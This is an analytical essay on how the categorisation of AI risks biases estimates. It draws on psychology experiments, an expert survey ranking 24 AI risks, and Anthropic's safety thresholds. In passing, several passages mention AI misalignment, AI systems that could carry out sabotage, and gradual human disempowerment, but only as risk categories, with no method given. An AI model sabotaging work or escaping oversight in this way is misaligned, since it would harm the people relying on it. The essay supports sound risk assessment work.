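Suppose the three child entries for gradual disempowerment are that people lose their influence over the economy (a 20 per cent chance), culture (15 per cent) and the state (10 per cent). The chance of at least one loss is between 20 and 45 per cent, and about 39 per cent if the losses are independent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that drift in one system spreads to others. If so, the losses tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one should be between 20 and 39 per cent. But the parent entry might mean that people lose their influence over all three. The chance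 of that can't exceed 10 per cent, the probability of the least likely loss. With the same three estimates, the probability of "gradual disempowerment" could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 45 per cent, depending on whether the assessor reads the entry as "any of these" or "all of these".

The bounds on the combined probability get wider as lists get longer. Twenty risks with a probability of 5 per cent each could have a combined probability anywhere from 5 to 100 per cent, or 64 per cent if they are independent. Readers can infer very little about the overall danger from a long list of small probabilities until someone estimates how much the entries overlap.

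### How categories change the estimates themselves

So far the estimates have stayed the same while the categories changed. In experiments, people's estimates change too.

Engineers use fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, to think about safety. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how the layout of such a tree affects people's judgements, using problems such as a car that won't start. When they removed branches, people moved much too little of the missing probability to the catch-all branch for other causes. This is a serious problem for AI risk lists that start from company policies, since readers are unlikely to allow for risks the lists omit, such as gradual disempowerment.

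Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. Adding detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. Adding examples below an entry therefore probably changes people's estimates less than turning those examples into separate entries.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their theory, each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability that A is true and B is false is:

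P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a category means describing it by naming its parts, which usually brings more evidence to mind. This can change the judged probability of an event even though the event itself stays the same. If A and B each have a support of 2, the judged probability of A is 50 per cent. If naming the parts of A raises its support to 3, its judged probability rises to 60 per cent. If naming the parts of B raises B's support to 3 instead, the judged probability of A falls to 40 per cent.

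Doctors make this error about patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". The last category on the short list covers the same illnesses as the last four on the long one, but doctors gave it 50 per cent and gave the four a total of 69 per cent. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 per cent on the short list and 16 per cent on the long one, although its description was the same on both.

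This experiment also shows how splitting a category can raise its total while lowering its rank. The unpacked category gained 19 percentage points, but its total was now divided among four lines, which averaged about 17 per cent each. The category was well ahead of gastroenteritis on the short list, but its average line on the long list was almost level with gastroenteritis. An AI risk list with one entry for gradual disempowerment and a dozen for kinds of misuse could therefore exaggerate the total for misuse while ranking every kind of misuse too low.

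Probability estimates for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes can also add up to more than 100 per cent. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility, but the average estimates added up to 164 per cent. When the researchers split medical students into two groups and asked one about survival in hospital and the other about death in hospital, the averages added up to 99 per cent. The excess seems to come from leaving several alternatives unnamed, since people did well when there was only one. An AI risk survey that gives each specialist only the entries in their own field has the same design as the question with four outcomes.

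In another of their experiments, the share of medical students who would order a brain scan rose from 20 to 32 per cent when the researchers named more possible diagnoses. They advise doctors to break broad categories into specific possibilities and compare these at similar levels of detail.

Unpacking does not always raise an estimate. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of its two parts, although it cannot be. This suggests that people average the two likelihoods. An assessor who expands "AI takes most paid work" into "AI takes most paid work or abolishes elections" makes the event more probable, but some readers will rate it lower because the second part sounds far-fetched.

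Using AI models as raters doesn't easily solve this problem. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test of two models on questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct, so the probabilities should add up to 1. When the researchers asked about each label separately, the probabilities from a model called Jev added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of 160 items. Those from Qwen3.8-27B added up to only 0.71 on average. Splitting a category could therefore inflate its total with one model and shrink it with another.

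### The pull towards equal shares

People also tend to spread their estimates too evenly. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical assessor starts by giving every listed category the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know. Across five studies, the effect appeared with both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible.

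Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgement as a weighted mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior belief in equal shares. In a simple version with *n* categories, where *b* is what the person would say without the bias and *w* is the weight on it:

judged share = w × b + (1 − w) × 1/n

Suppose *w* is 0.7 and an expert believes that gradual disempowerment accounts for 80 per cent of the expected harm and cyberattacks for 20 per cent. With one entry for each, the expert's answers would be 71 and 29 per cent. If the assessor splits cyberattacks into four entries, the share for gradual disempowerment drops to 62 per cent. The cyberattack entries rise to a combined 38 per cent, although each is below 10 per cent. An analyst who knew *w* could recover the original 80 per cent, but *w* differs between people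 and subjects. It is probably lowest for risks like gradual disempowerment, about which people have the least direct evidence.

The wording of a single question can have a similar effect. Fox and Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that people answer differently if they are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week or whether the hottest day will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. In one of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40 per cent with a wording that suggested two outcomes and 23 per cent with one that drew attention to all the candidates.

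Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, ran a preregistered replication of four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans and call it mostly successful. The effect appeared again for the job applicant and in most of the other estimates, but was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for the effect in one of the questions, or in the study where people chose between two options instead of stating a probability.

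There is stronger evidence that splitting categories changes how people divide money, which may matter more for AI because many risk lists exist to guide budgets. In a replication of an earlier study, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked 121 people at an American university to divide a hypothetical student aid budget of $42.6 million between income brackets. One group saw five brackets up to $75,000 and one above it. The other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The first group gave 94.7 per cent of the money to families with incomes up to $75,000, and the second gave them 49.4 per cent. The original study found 95.9 and 47.7 per cent. A clear effect remained in a second experiment, where participants saw both sets of brackets and used the last digit of their student number to pick one, so they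 knew the division was arbitrary.

Other results have replicated less consistently. Xing and colleagues note that three attempts failed to reproduce an experiment in which people seemed to choose sweets according to how the researchers had divided them between bowls. Ding and Feldman cite a different, successful replication of the article that first reported the experiment. An assessor should expect the number of entries to distort how people share out a budget and to have a smaller, less predictable effect on probability estimates, but has little reason to expect it to affect every choice.

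Putting narrow entries under broader headings helps only partly. In a study that Xing and colleagues describe, people divided donations between one international charity fund and four local ones. The international fund received 21 per cent when all five were listed at the same level, and 55 per cent when the four local funds were grouped under a single "local" heading. The heading removed the advantage of having four entries, but people then seemed to split the money about equally between the two top-level options. Whoever chooses the top level of an AI risk list therefore has the most influence over the result.

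Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, classify both splitting effects and the tendency to give categories equal shares as hard to correct. They recommend having people rank the events first and then judge how many times more likely one is than another, instead of dividing a fixed total of points among them. They also advise against comparing very likely categories with very unlikely ones, which is hard to avoid on a list that includes both common jailbreaks and human extinction. None of these remedies fully removes the biases, which strengthens Morgan and colleagues' case for repeating a ranking with different categories.

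### When a part seems likelier than the whole

A specific story can seem more probable than the broad class that contains it. This is always a mistake, because every case of the story is also a case of the class. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, after the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone.

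In one study, 245 Canadian students estimated the chances of disasters in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2 per cent. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood with the same death toll. Their average answer was 3.1 per cent, although the first question covered any such flood as well as many others.

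Professional experience did not prevent the error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, some of the 115 participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Their average was 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland that year, and their average was 0.47 per cent. When the researchers asked physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, 91 per cent of the rankings put a pair of symptoms above the less likely of the two on its own.

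The added detail misleads people because it supplies a cause. A massive flood is easier to picture when an earthquake causes it. Both running examples can mislead people in the same way. "A criminal group jailbreaks a model and shuts down a hospital's network" may seem more likely than "a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down a hospital's network". The story about a company whose share price falls when its board overrules the AI can make gradual disempowerment more convincing, even though every added detail makes that exact story less likely.

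On balance, the error probably makes broad entries rank too low. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A planned attack usually needs a series of likely steps. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the other kind, since it could happen by many routes, none especially likely when described in detail. When an assessor splits a broad risk, one vivid part may therefore rank above the original entry, even though splitting usually lowers the rank of the parts.

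Rewording a question can make people much less likely to give a narrow category a higher figure than the broader one that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had also had one. With this wording, 65 per cent of students gave the second group a higher figure. The error rate fell to 25 per cent when the question asked how many out of 100 men, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many were over 55. These problems were designed to produce errors, so the rates don't show how common the mistake is in ordinary work.

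Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider the conjunction fallacy easy to correct because most people accept the rule once someone points it out. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and participants in the flood and forecasting studies couldn't because each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman found that training in statistics helped when people compared the two statements directly and made no difference when they saw only one. Experts who rate separate parts of an AI risk list also see only one of the two, so the person who combines their answers has to check that no child entry is rated more probable than its parent.

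### Why risk matrices make the problem worse

Many organisations avoid exact probabilities by using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Murphy and Matthews describe this as the typical way to evaluate AI risks, and note that the scores rest mainly on intuition and analysis of the particular use. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such a grid can rate the smaller of two risks higher, even if every input is correct.

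Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and severity into three bands each, scored 1, 2 and 3, and the assessor multiplies the two scores. The likelihood bands are below 10 per cent, 10 to 50 per cent, and above 50 per cent. The severity bands are losses below 100, from 100 to 1,000, and above 1,000.

| Risk | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack that blacks out a region | 9% | 10,000 | 900 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
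| Theft of one company's customer data | 12% | 110 | 13.2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The blackout's expected loss is 68 times that of the data theft, but the data theft gets the higher score. This happens because a boundary separates their similar probabilities, while their very different losses fall in neighbouring bands. Cox warned that risk matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when more likely risks tend to be less severe. AI risk lists often follow this pattern, ranging from frequent jailbreaks that do little harm to improbable catastrophes.

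Splitting can move a risk across these boundaries. A third risk with a probability of 45 per cent and a loss of 900 has an expected loss of 405 and a score of 4. If an assessor divides it into five mutually exclusive versions with a probability of 9 per cent each, every version drops to the lowest likelihood band and scores 2. Each version has an expected loss of 81, about six times that of the data theft, but now ranks below it. Adding the five scores doesn't help, because it gives 10 for a risk that scored 4 as a single entry.

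Broad risks are also hard to place in one cell. Gradual disempowerment could end in comfortable powerlessness or in extinction, and a single severity band hides that difference. In the example above, the top band has no upper limit, so extinction would score the same as a loss of 1,001. More bands would reduce some of these errors, but an assessor who already has rough probabilities and losses can avoid them by multiplying those figures directly.

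Most of the errors leave a sign that an assessor can look for in a finished list:

| Cause | Direction of the error | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| One danger split into several entries | Each part ranks too low | Several mid-ranked entries would lead the list if merged |
| Nested risks added together | The total is too high | The same harm appears under two entries |
| Unpacking | The unpacked category's total rises and the others fall | Estimates for the parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole |
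| Missing categories | The listed risks look too large | "Other" barely grows when someone removes an entry |
| Pull towards equal shares | Small risks look too large and large ones too small | Answers cluster around 100 per cent divided by the number of entries |
| Conjunction error | A vivid part outranks its class | A child entry is more probable than its parent |
| Risk matrix | A larger risk can score lower | The order changes when the assessor multiplies probability by loss |

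## What happened when 272 experts ranked 24 AI risks

Few surveys have asked experts to compare AI risks with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. The subdomains include drivers, weaknesses and outcomes, and the experts rated them all on one scale.

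### How the study worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. To qualify, experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk.

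Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. This rule keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that a different group rated each risk. The groups ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. If one group is more pessimistic in general, its risk will rank higher for that reason alone.

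For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep up their current practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The scale defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

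| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
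| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The researchers summarised each risk by its mean severity and by the average number of points that experts gave to the catastrophic level. Mean severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its share of the points. For example, if an expert gives the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points, the mean severity is 3.45.

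Mean severity, like expected damage, doesn't show how extreme the possible outcomes are. A risk gets a mean severity of 3 if an expert is certain of 1 to 99 casualties, but also if the expert sees a 50% chance of almost no harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths.

### The results

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Link in the chain | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
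|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Capability | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Driver | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Event and outcome | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | Outcome | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | Event and outcome | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of these five risks is not well established. Their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points, and all five intervals for catastrophe include 17 and 18 per cent.

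The order also depends on the summary measure. Competitive dynamics is level with the top risks on mean severity but almost five percentage points behind dangerous capabilities on the chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment isn't among the top five on mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about 17 per cent, well above the 12.8 per cent for false information. False information ranks higher on mean severity because likely but less extreme harm also raises the mean.

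The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues use 10 per cent only as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The project's chart page, MIT's *Severity Rankings*, describes its bars as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", but each expert spread points over all five levels. So the 21.5 per cent is an average probability and doesn't mean that about a fifth of the panel expects a catastrophe.

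Mitigations changed the order considerably. Competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7 per cent, which put it below environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). The slower social and environmental risks therefore look relatively worse with some mitigation. In their comments, the experts mostly attributed this to economic structures that safeguards on AI models can't change.

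There are other possible explanations. Saeri and colleagues note that risks with high starting figures had more room to fall, and that each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. They kept the scenario vague because a specific budget or policy would have steered the answers. One participant wondered how much of the difference came from people's habit of subtracting a round number such as 5 or 10 points.

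### A driver, a capability and a use compete for first place

Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest mean severity. All three can also be parts of a single scenario, as in the example of the rushed model and the hospital's network. An expert who thinks such a scenario is likely has a reason to rate all three highly, and a funder who asks which is worst is asking which part of the scenario is most responsible for the harm.

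The weapons category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. The capabilities category covers harm from the AI's abilities themselves, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues accept in a footnote that AI help with a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. They chose this taxonomy partly so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks, since its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive, but the footnote describes the categories more accurately.

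The experts don't seem to have fully allowed for the overlap. If every AI weapons catastrophe depends on a dangerous capability, the figure for dangerous capabilities has to cover all of those catastrophes as well as those from misalignment and accidents. But the panel put dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent and AI weapons at 21.0 per cent, which leaves half a percentage point for catastrophes without a human attacker. It put misalignment alone at about 17 per cent.

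The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because different groups gave them, some autonomous weapons may need none of the listed capabilities, and the same catastrophe could involve both misalignment and weapons. A more likely explanation is that people who rated the broader category didn't think of everything in it, as in the experiments where people judged a vivid part more probable than the whole.

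The written comments show that experts had no common rule for how much of an effect to attribute to its cause. One expert counted damage at the cause as well as at the effect, giving governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. Another counted damage only at the effect, giving lack of transparency a low rating because the risks that follow from it already include that damage. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can't both apply to the same list.

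Feedback between rounds could lead more experts to adopt one of these approaches without showing that it was right. After reading other people's comments, one expert revised their scores for competitive dynamics because they thought quite severe harms could be traced back to it. The Delphi method helps when experts have misunderstood a definition, but here the definitions allowed both readings.

### Where the two running examples fall

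Gradual disempowerment has no category of its own, and the nearest is loss of human agency and autonomy. One expert cited gradual disempowerment as a reason for putting the chance of catastrophe in this category at 10 per cent under business as usual and 5 per cent with mitigations. Another put the chance of severe harm at 10 per cent, mainly because of suicides among people who rely on chatbots for emotional support. The category's average therefore combines estimates based on very different concerns.

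Other parts of the argument for gradual disempowerment fall under different risks. Lost wages come under inequality and unemployment, and machine-made culture under the devaluation of human effort. If a few people keep control, the harm comes under power centralization, and Saeri and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' argument when they discuss why that risk persists. One participant suspected that multi-agent risks would be the main route to gradual disempowerment, because people could lose track of millions of interacting AI agents while depending on them too much to turn them off.

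Gradual disempowerment therefore can't come first in this ranking, however much the experts worry about it. Adding up the categories wouldn't give its total harm either, because each one also includes unrelated harm.

The five-year horizon lowers its rating further. Duvenaud's high estimate of doom runs to 2100, and a process that takes decades would do most of its damage after 2030. The researchers reasonably worried that a shorter period would tie experts too closely to current models, and that ten to fifteen years would add much more uncertainty without making the results more useful. But a low five-year score is weak evidence of a slow risk's eventual size or of how soon people need to act. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might all come within those five years.

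The severity scale is also hard to apply to a scenario in which people live comfortably but can no longer influence the economy or the state. Nobody has died, and perhaps nobody has lost money. An expert could call this catastrophic because it resembles authoritarian lock-in, or rate it low because most of the other kinds of harm are absent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social and economic change, which could bias the estimates.

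The jailbreak class is too narrow to have its own category. As a weakness, it fits best under AI security vulnerabilities, though experts also mentioned jailbreaking in comments about toxic content and the reliability of AI systems. The harm in the running example comes under weapons and cyberattacks. That category ranges from governments' autonomous weapons programmes to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools, so its 21.0 per cent does not measure how much any one class of jailbreak contributes.

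### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Given these estimates, the chance that at least one of the 24 risks leads to catastrophe could be anywhere from 21.5 to 100 per cent. The lower bound is the highest estimate for any single risk. The upper bound is 100 per cent because 18 of the risks have estimates of 10 per cent or more, which add up to at least 180 per cent.

If the risks were independent, the chance would be near the top of that range. Taking the five published figures, 10 per cent for the other 13 risks that reached that level, and 5 per cent for the remaining six gives:

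1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 × 0.90¹³ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 0.93

The risks are not independent, so the 93 per cent is only an illustration. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. They warn against reading the 18 figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe. Reanalysing the data can't establish that chance, because the severity questions covered one risk at a time. One more question, about the chance of any AI catastrophe, would have helped.

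MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), repeats the warning against combining the figures. It also quotes Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, who finds it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe "across so many areas". Even one such chance is a good reason to worry, but the number of areas adds to the concern only to the extent that they contain different catastrophes. If most of the areas describe the same few events from different angles, experts with the same beliefs could report five alarming areas or fifty, depending on how the risks are categorised.

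### Merging two of the top concerns

The study also asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they knew the area well. This avoids the problem of different groups rating different risks. The leading choices were:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
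| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related risks. Disinformation covers the use of AI for propaganda, censorship or surveillance, while loss of consensus reality covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without a shared view of the facts. A list could easily have combined them into one entry, such as "AI damages public knowledge".

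The share of experts who chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both is between 22.1 per cent, if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, and 43.7 per cent, if nobody chose both. A merged entry would overtake weapons and cyberattacks unless at least 16.9 per cent of all experts, or more than three-quarters of those who chose loss of consensus reality, had chosen both. If the two choices were independent, the merged entry would have about 39 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks therefore probably rank first only because the list splits one subject into two.

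Merging overlapping risks could also put weapons back in first place. The weapons and cyberattacks category overlaps heavily with dangerous capabilities, and merging the two would give between 26.8 and 48.4 per cent. If both pairs are merged, the published percentages don't establish which ranks first.

Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. With each expert's set of choices, anyone could replace each range with an exact figure by counting how many people chose both members of a pair. These counts still wouldn't fully show how the experts would have voted on a shorter list. An expert who chose both disinformation and consensus reality would have had one choice left over on that list, and might have given it to weapons.

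The vote also differs from the severity ratings in places. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that experts may worry more about prominent risks outside their own field, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation would also matter for gradual disempowerment, since dependence on AI is one of its proposed causes.

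### What counted as catastrophic

The definition of catastrophe covers very different events, including a loss of $100 billion, the deaths of a million people, and human extinction. Treating the first two as equivalent values each death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues recognise that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The mismatch is at least as large at a lower level, which includes both an authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million.

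The researchers accepted this because any scale for 24 unlike risks needs such comparisons, and they thought setting the levels properly would take a separate Delphi study. They did test the scale by having six people think aloud as they used it. The financial threshold for catastrophe was originally $10 billion, but some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so they raised it to $100 billion. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level. A sixth level would have filled the gap but made the survey harder to complete.

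Broad categories are more likely to reach the money threshold if experts count losses that build up over time, as some did in their comments. They described AI scams and cyberattacks as already past a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. Counted this way, millions of small frauds can add up to a catastrophe. If the list had divided fraud by country, many of the parts would have stayed below the threshold, even though the total losses would have been the same.

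Another participant pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would reach the threshold if they were all out of work for one year, even in a future that was good overall. At the bottom of the scale, a category that covers the whole world for five years can hardly cause less than $10,000 of damage, so some experts gave no points to the negligible level. These levels suit single incidents better than worldwide categories, which may help explain why the highest mean severities are so close together.

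The five-level scale could also have raised the catastrophe figures, because the pull towards equal shares would draw each level towards 20 points. If the evidence gets 70 per cent of the weight, the illustrative figure used earlier, someone who considers catastrophe impossible would still give it 6 points. That is close to the lowest figures in the study, where every risk kept at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Nobody has tested whether this happened. Researchers could check by giving a second group a scale with more levels below catastrophe and seeing whether the catastrophic share falls.

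AI welfare, which concerns harm to AI systems that might be able to suffer, fitted the scale so badly that the researchers left it out of their main charts. None of the ten kinds of harm applied to AI systems, so they told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which the experts found difficult. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the total harm might be many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. Suffering that severe and a large financial loss would both get the top rating. The researchers warn that the low ratings for AI welfare don't mean the panel considered it unimportant, and that the study probably undercounts harm to animals too.

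### Why the researchers accepted broad categories

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may hide important differences within each risk, and that some of the risks interact. They kept the list at 24 to limit the work for experts. Besides severity, experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. An expert who knew every area would have had to complete 48 severity distributions and 672 other ratings, and splitting every category in two would have doubled both numbers.

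That is a convincing reason not to split every category, but the researchers could have split or merged a few for a random half of the panel. This would have shown how much the ranking depends on how the risks are divided, without giving anyone more work. They propose a related follow-up study of the variation within the highest-priority risks.

They also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so their results rank the risks by perceived size, not by priority. Comparing the two scenarios gives only weak evidence about this, since experts may have imagined different measures.

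### Outside criticism and the gap with forecasters

When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if the answer was "not much", AI might not have raised the risks at all, and people might associate it with every risk because it is becoming part of almost everything.

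The experts' comments lend this question some support. One participant considered environmental harm severe even without AI. Another asked whether to measure the harm from biased systems in absolute terms or against what would happen without AI, and gave the example of a kidney function formula that works less well for some patients, who might otherwise get no test at all. The definitions aren't consistent about which measure to use. An estimate of all the damage from cyberattacks that involve AI can be much larger than an estimate of the damage that AI adds, and people deciding on AI policy usually need the second. Grilo's question shows that the survey didn't measure the added risk separately, but not that this risk is small.

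The panel's figures are also far above those from forecasting tournaments, which Saeri and colleagues put at 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The highest is about a sixtieth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities. Much of the gap could come from different definitions. One tournament counted only events that killed about 800 million people, whereas the panel's threshold was one million deaths or $100 billion. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would meet only the panel's threshold.

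The difference in definitions may not explain everything. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. People worried about AI may also be more likely to join a survey on AI risk. Each expert also rated the areas they had chosen to work on. But the researchers wanted people who could tell 24 technical risks apart, which general forecasters might not be able to do.

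They add that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. The forecast they cite was for an event causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A thousand deaths would count only as "severe" on the study's scale, so the similarity offers little support for the panel's estimates of events that kill a million people. A proper comparison would require asking the panel and the forecasters the same question, with separate thresholds for deaths and money.

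## How frontier safety frameworks choose which risks to cover

Companies that build the most advanced AI models set their priorities differently from Saeri and colleagues' panel. Several of them publish a frontier safety framework, a document that names a few severe dangers, sets capability thresholds for them, and explains what the company will do when a model reaches one. The companies mostly don't rank these dangers against each other. Under a framework, staff test and prepare safeguards only for the dangers it includes, however large the others are, so a company sets its priorities mostly through its rule for which dangers to include.

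These choices also affect the law. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and has four thresholds:

1. **Non-novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
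2. **Novel chemical or biological weapons.** A model can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
3. **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. **Automated research.** AI systems can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

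Automated research could help bring about the other three dangers, since Anthropic writes that faster AI research alone could make "all of the threats listed above (and more)" develop very quickly. The risks are therefore nested, and an assessor who added up the expected harm from the four thresholds would count some weapons attacks twice. Anthropic requires its regular risk reports to assess each threat and include an overall assessment, where its staff can correct for the overlap.

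The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. It assesses individual pathways to harm and then the risk as a whole. Anthropic also argues there that its threat modelling is sufficient. Any safety argument built on a list of pathways depends on this claim, because a missing pathway could account for most of the danger.

The policy also shows how ease of measurement can narrow which parts of a risk a company tests. The threshold for automated research covers several fields, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess than the others, though still difficult. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold,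 and doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Whether this threshold has been met also depends on what is being assessed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a prospectus amendment on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns where the company's research is heading.

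Anthropic has also split and merged its categories. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in March 2025 it divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically faster progress. The current version has a single threshold again. Splitting a threshold mainly gives the company an earlier warning but requires more testing, whereas splitting an entry on a ranked list would push its parts down the order.

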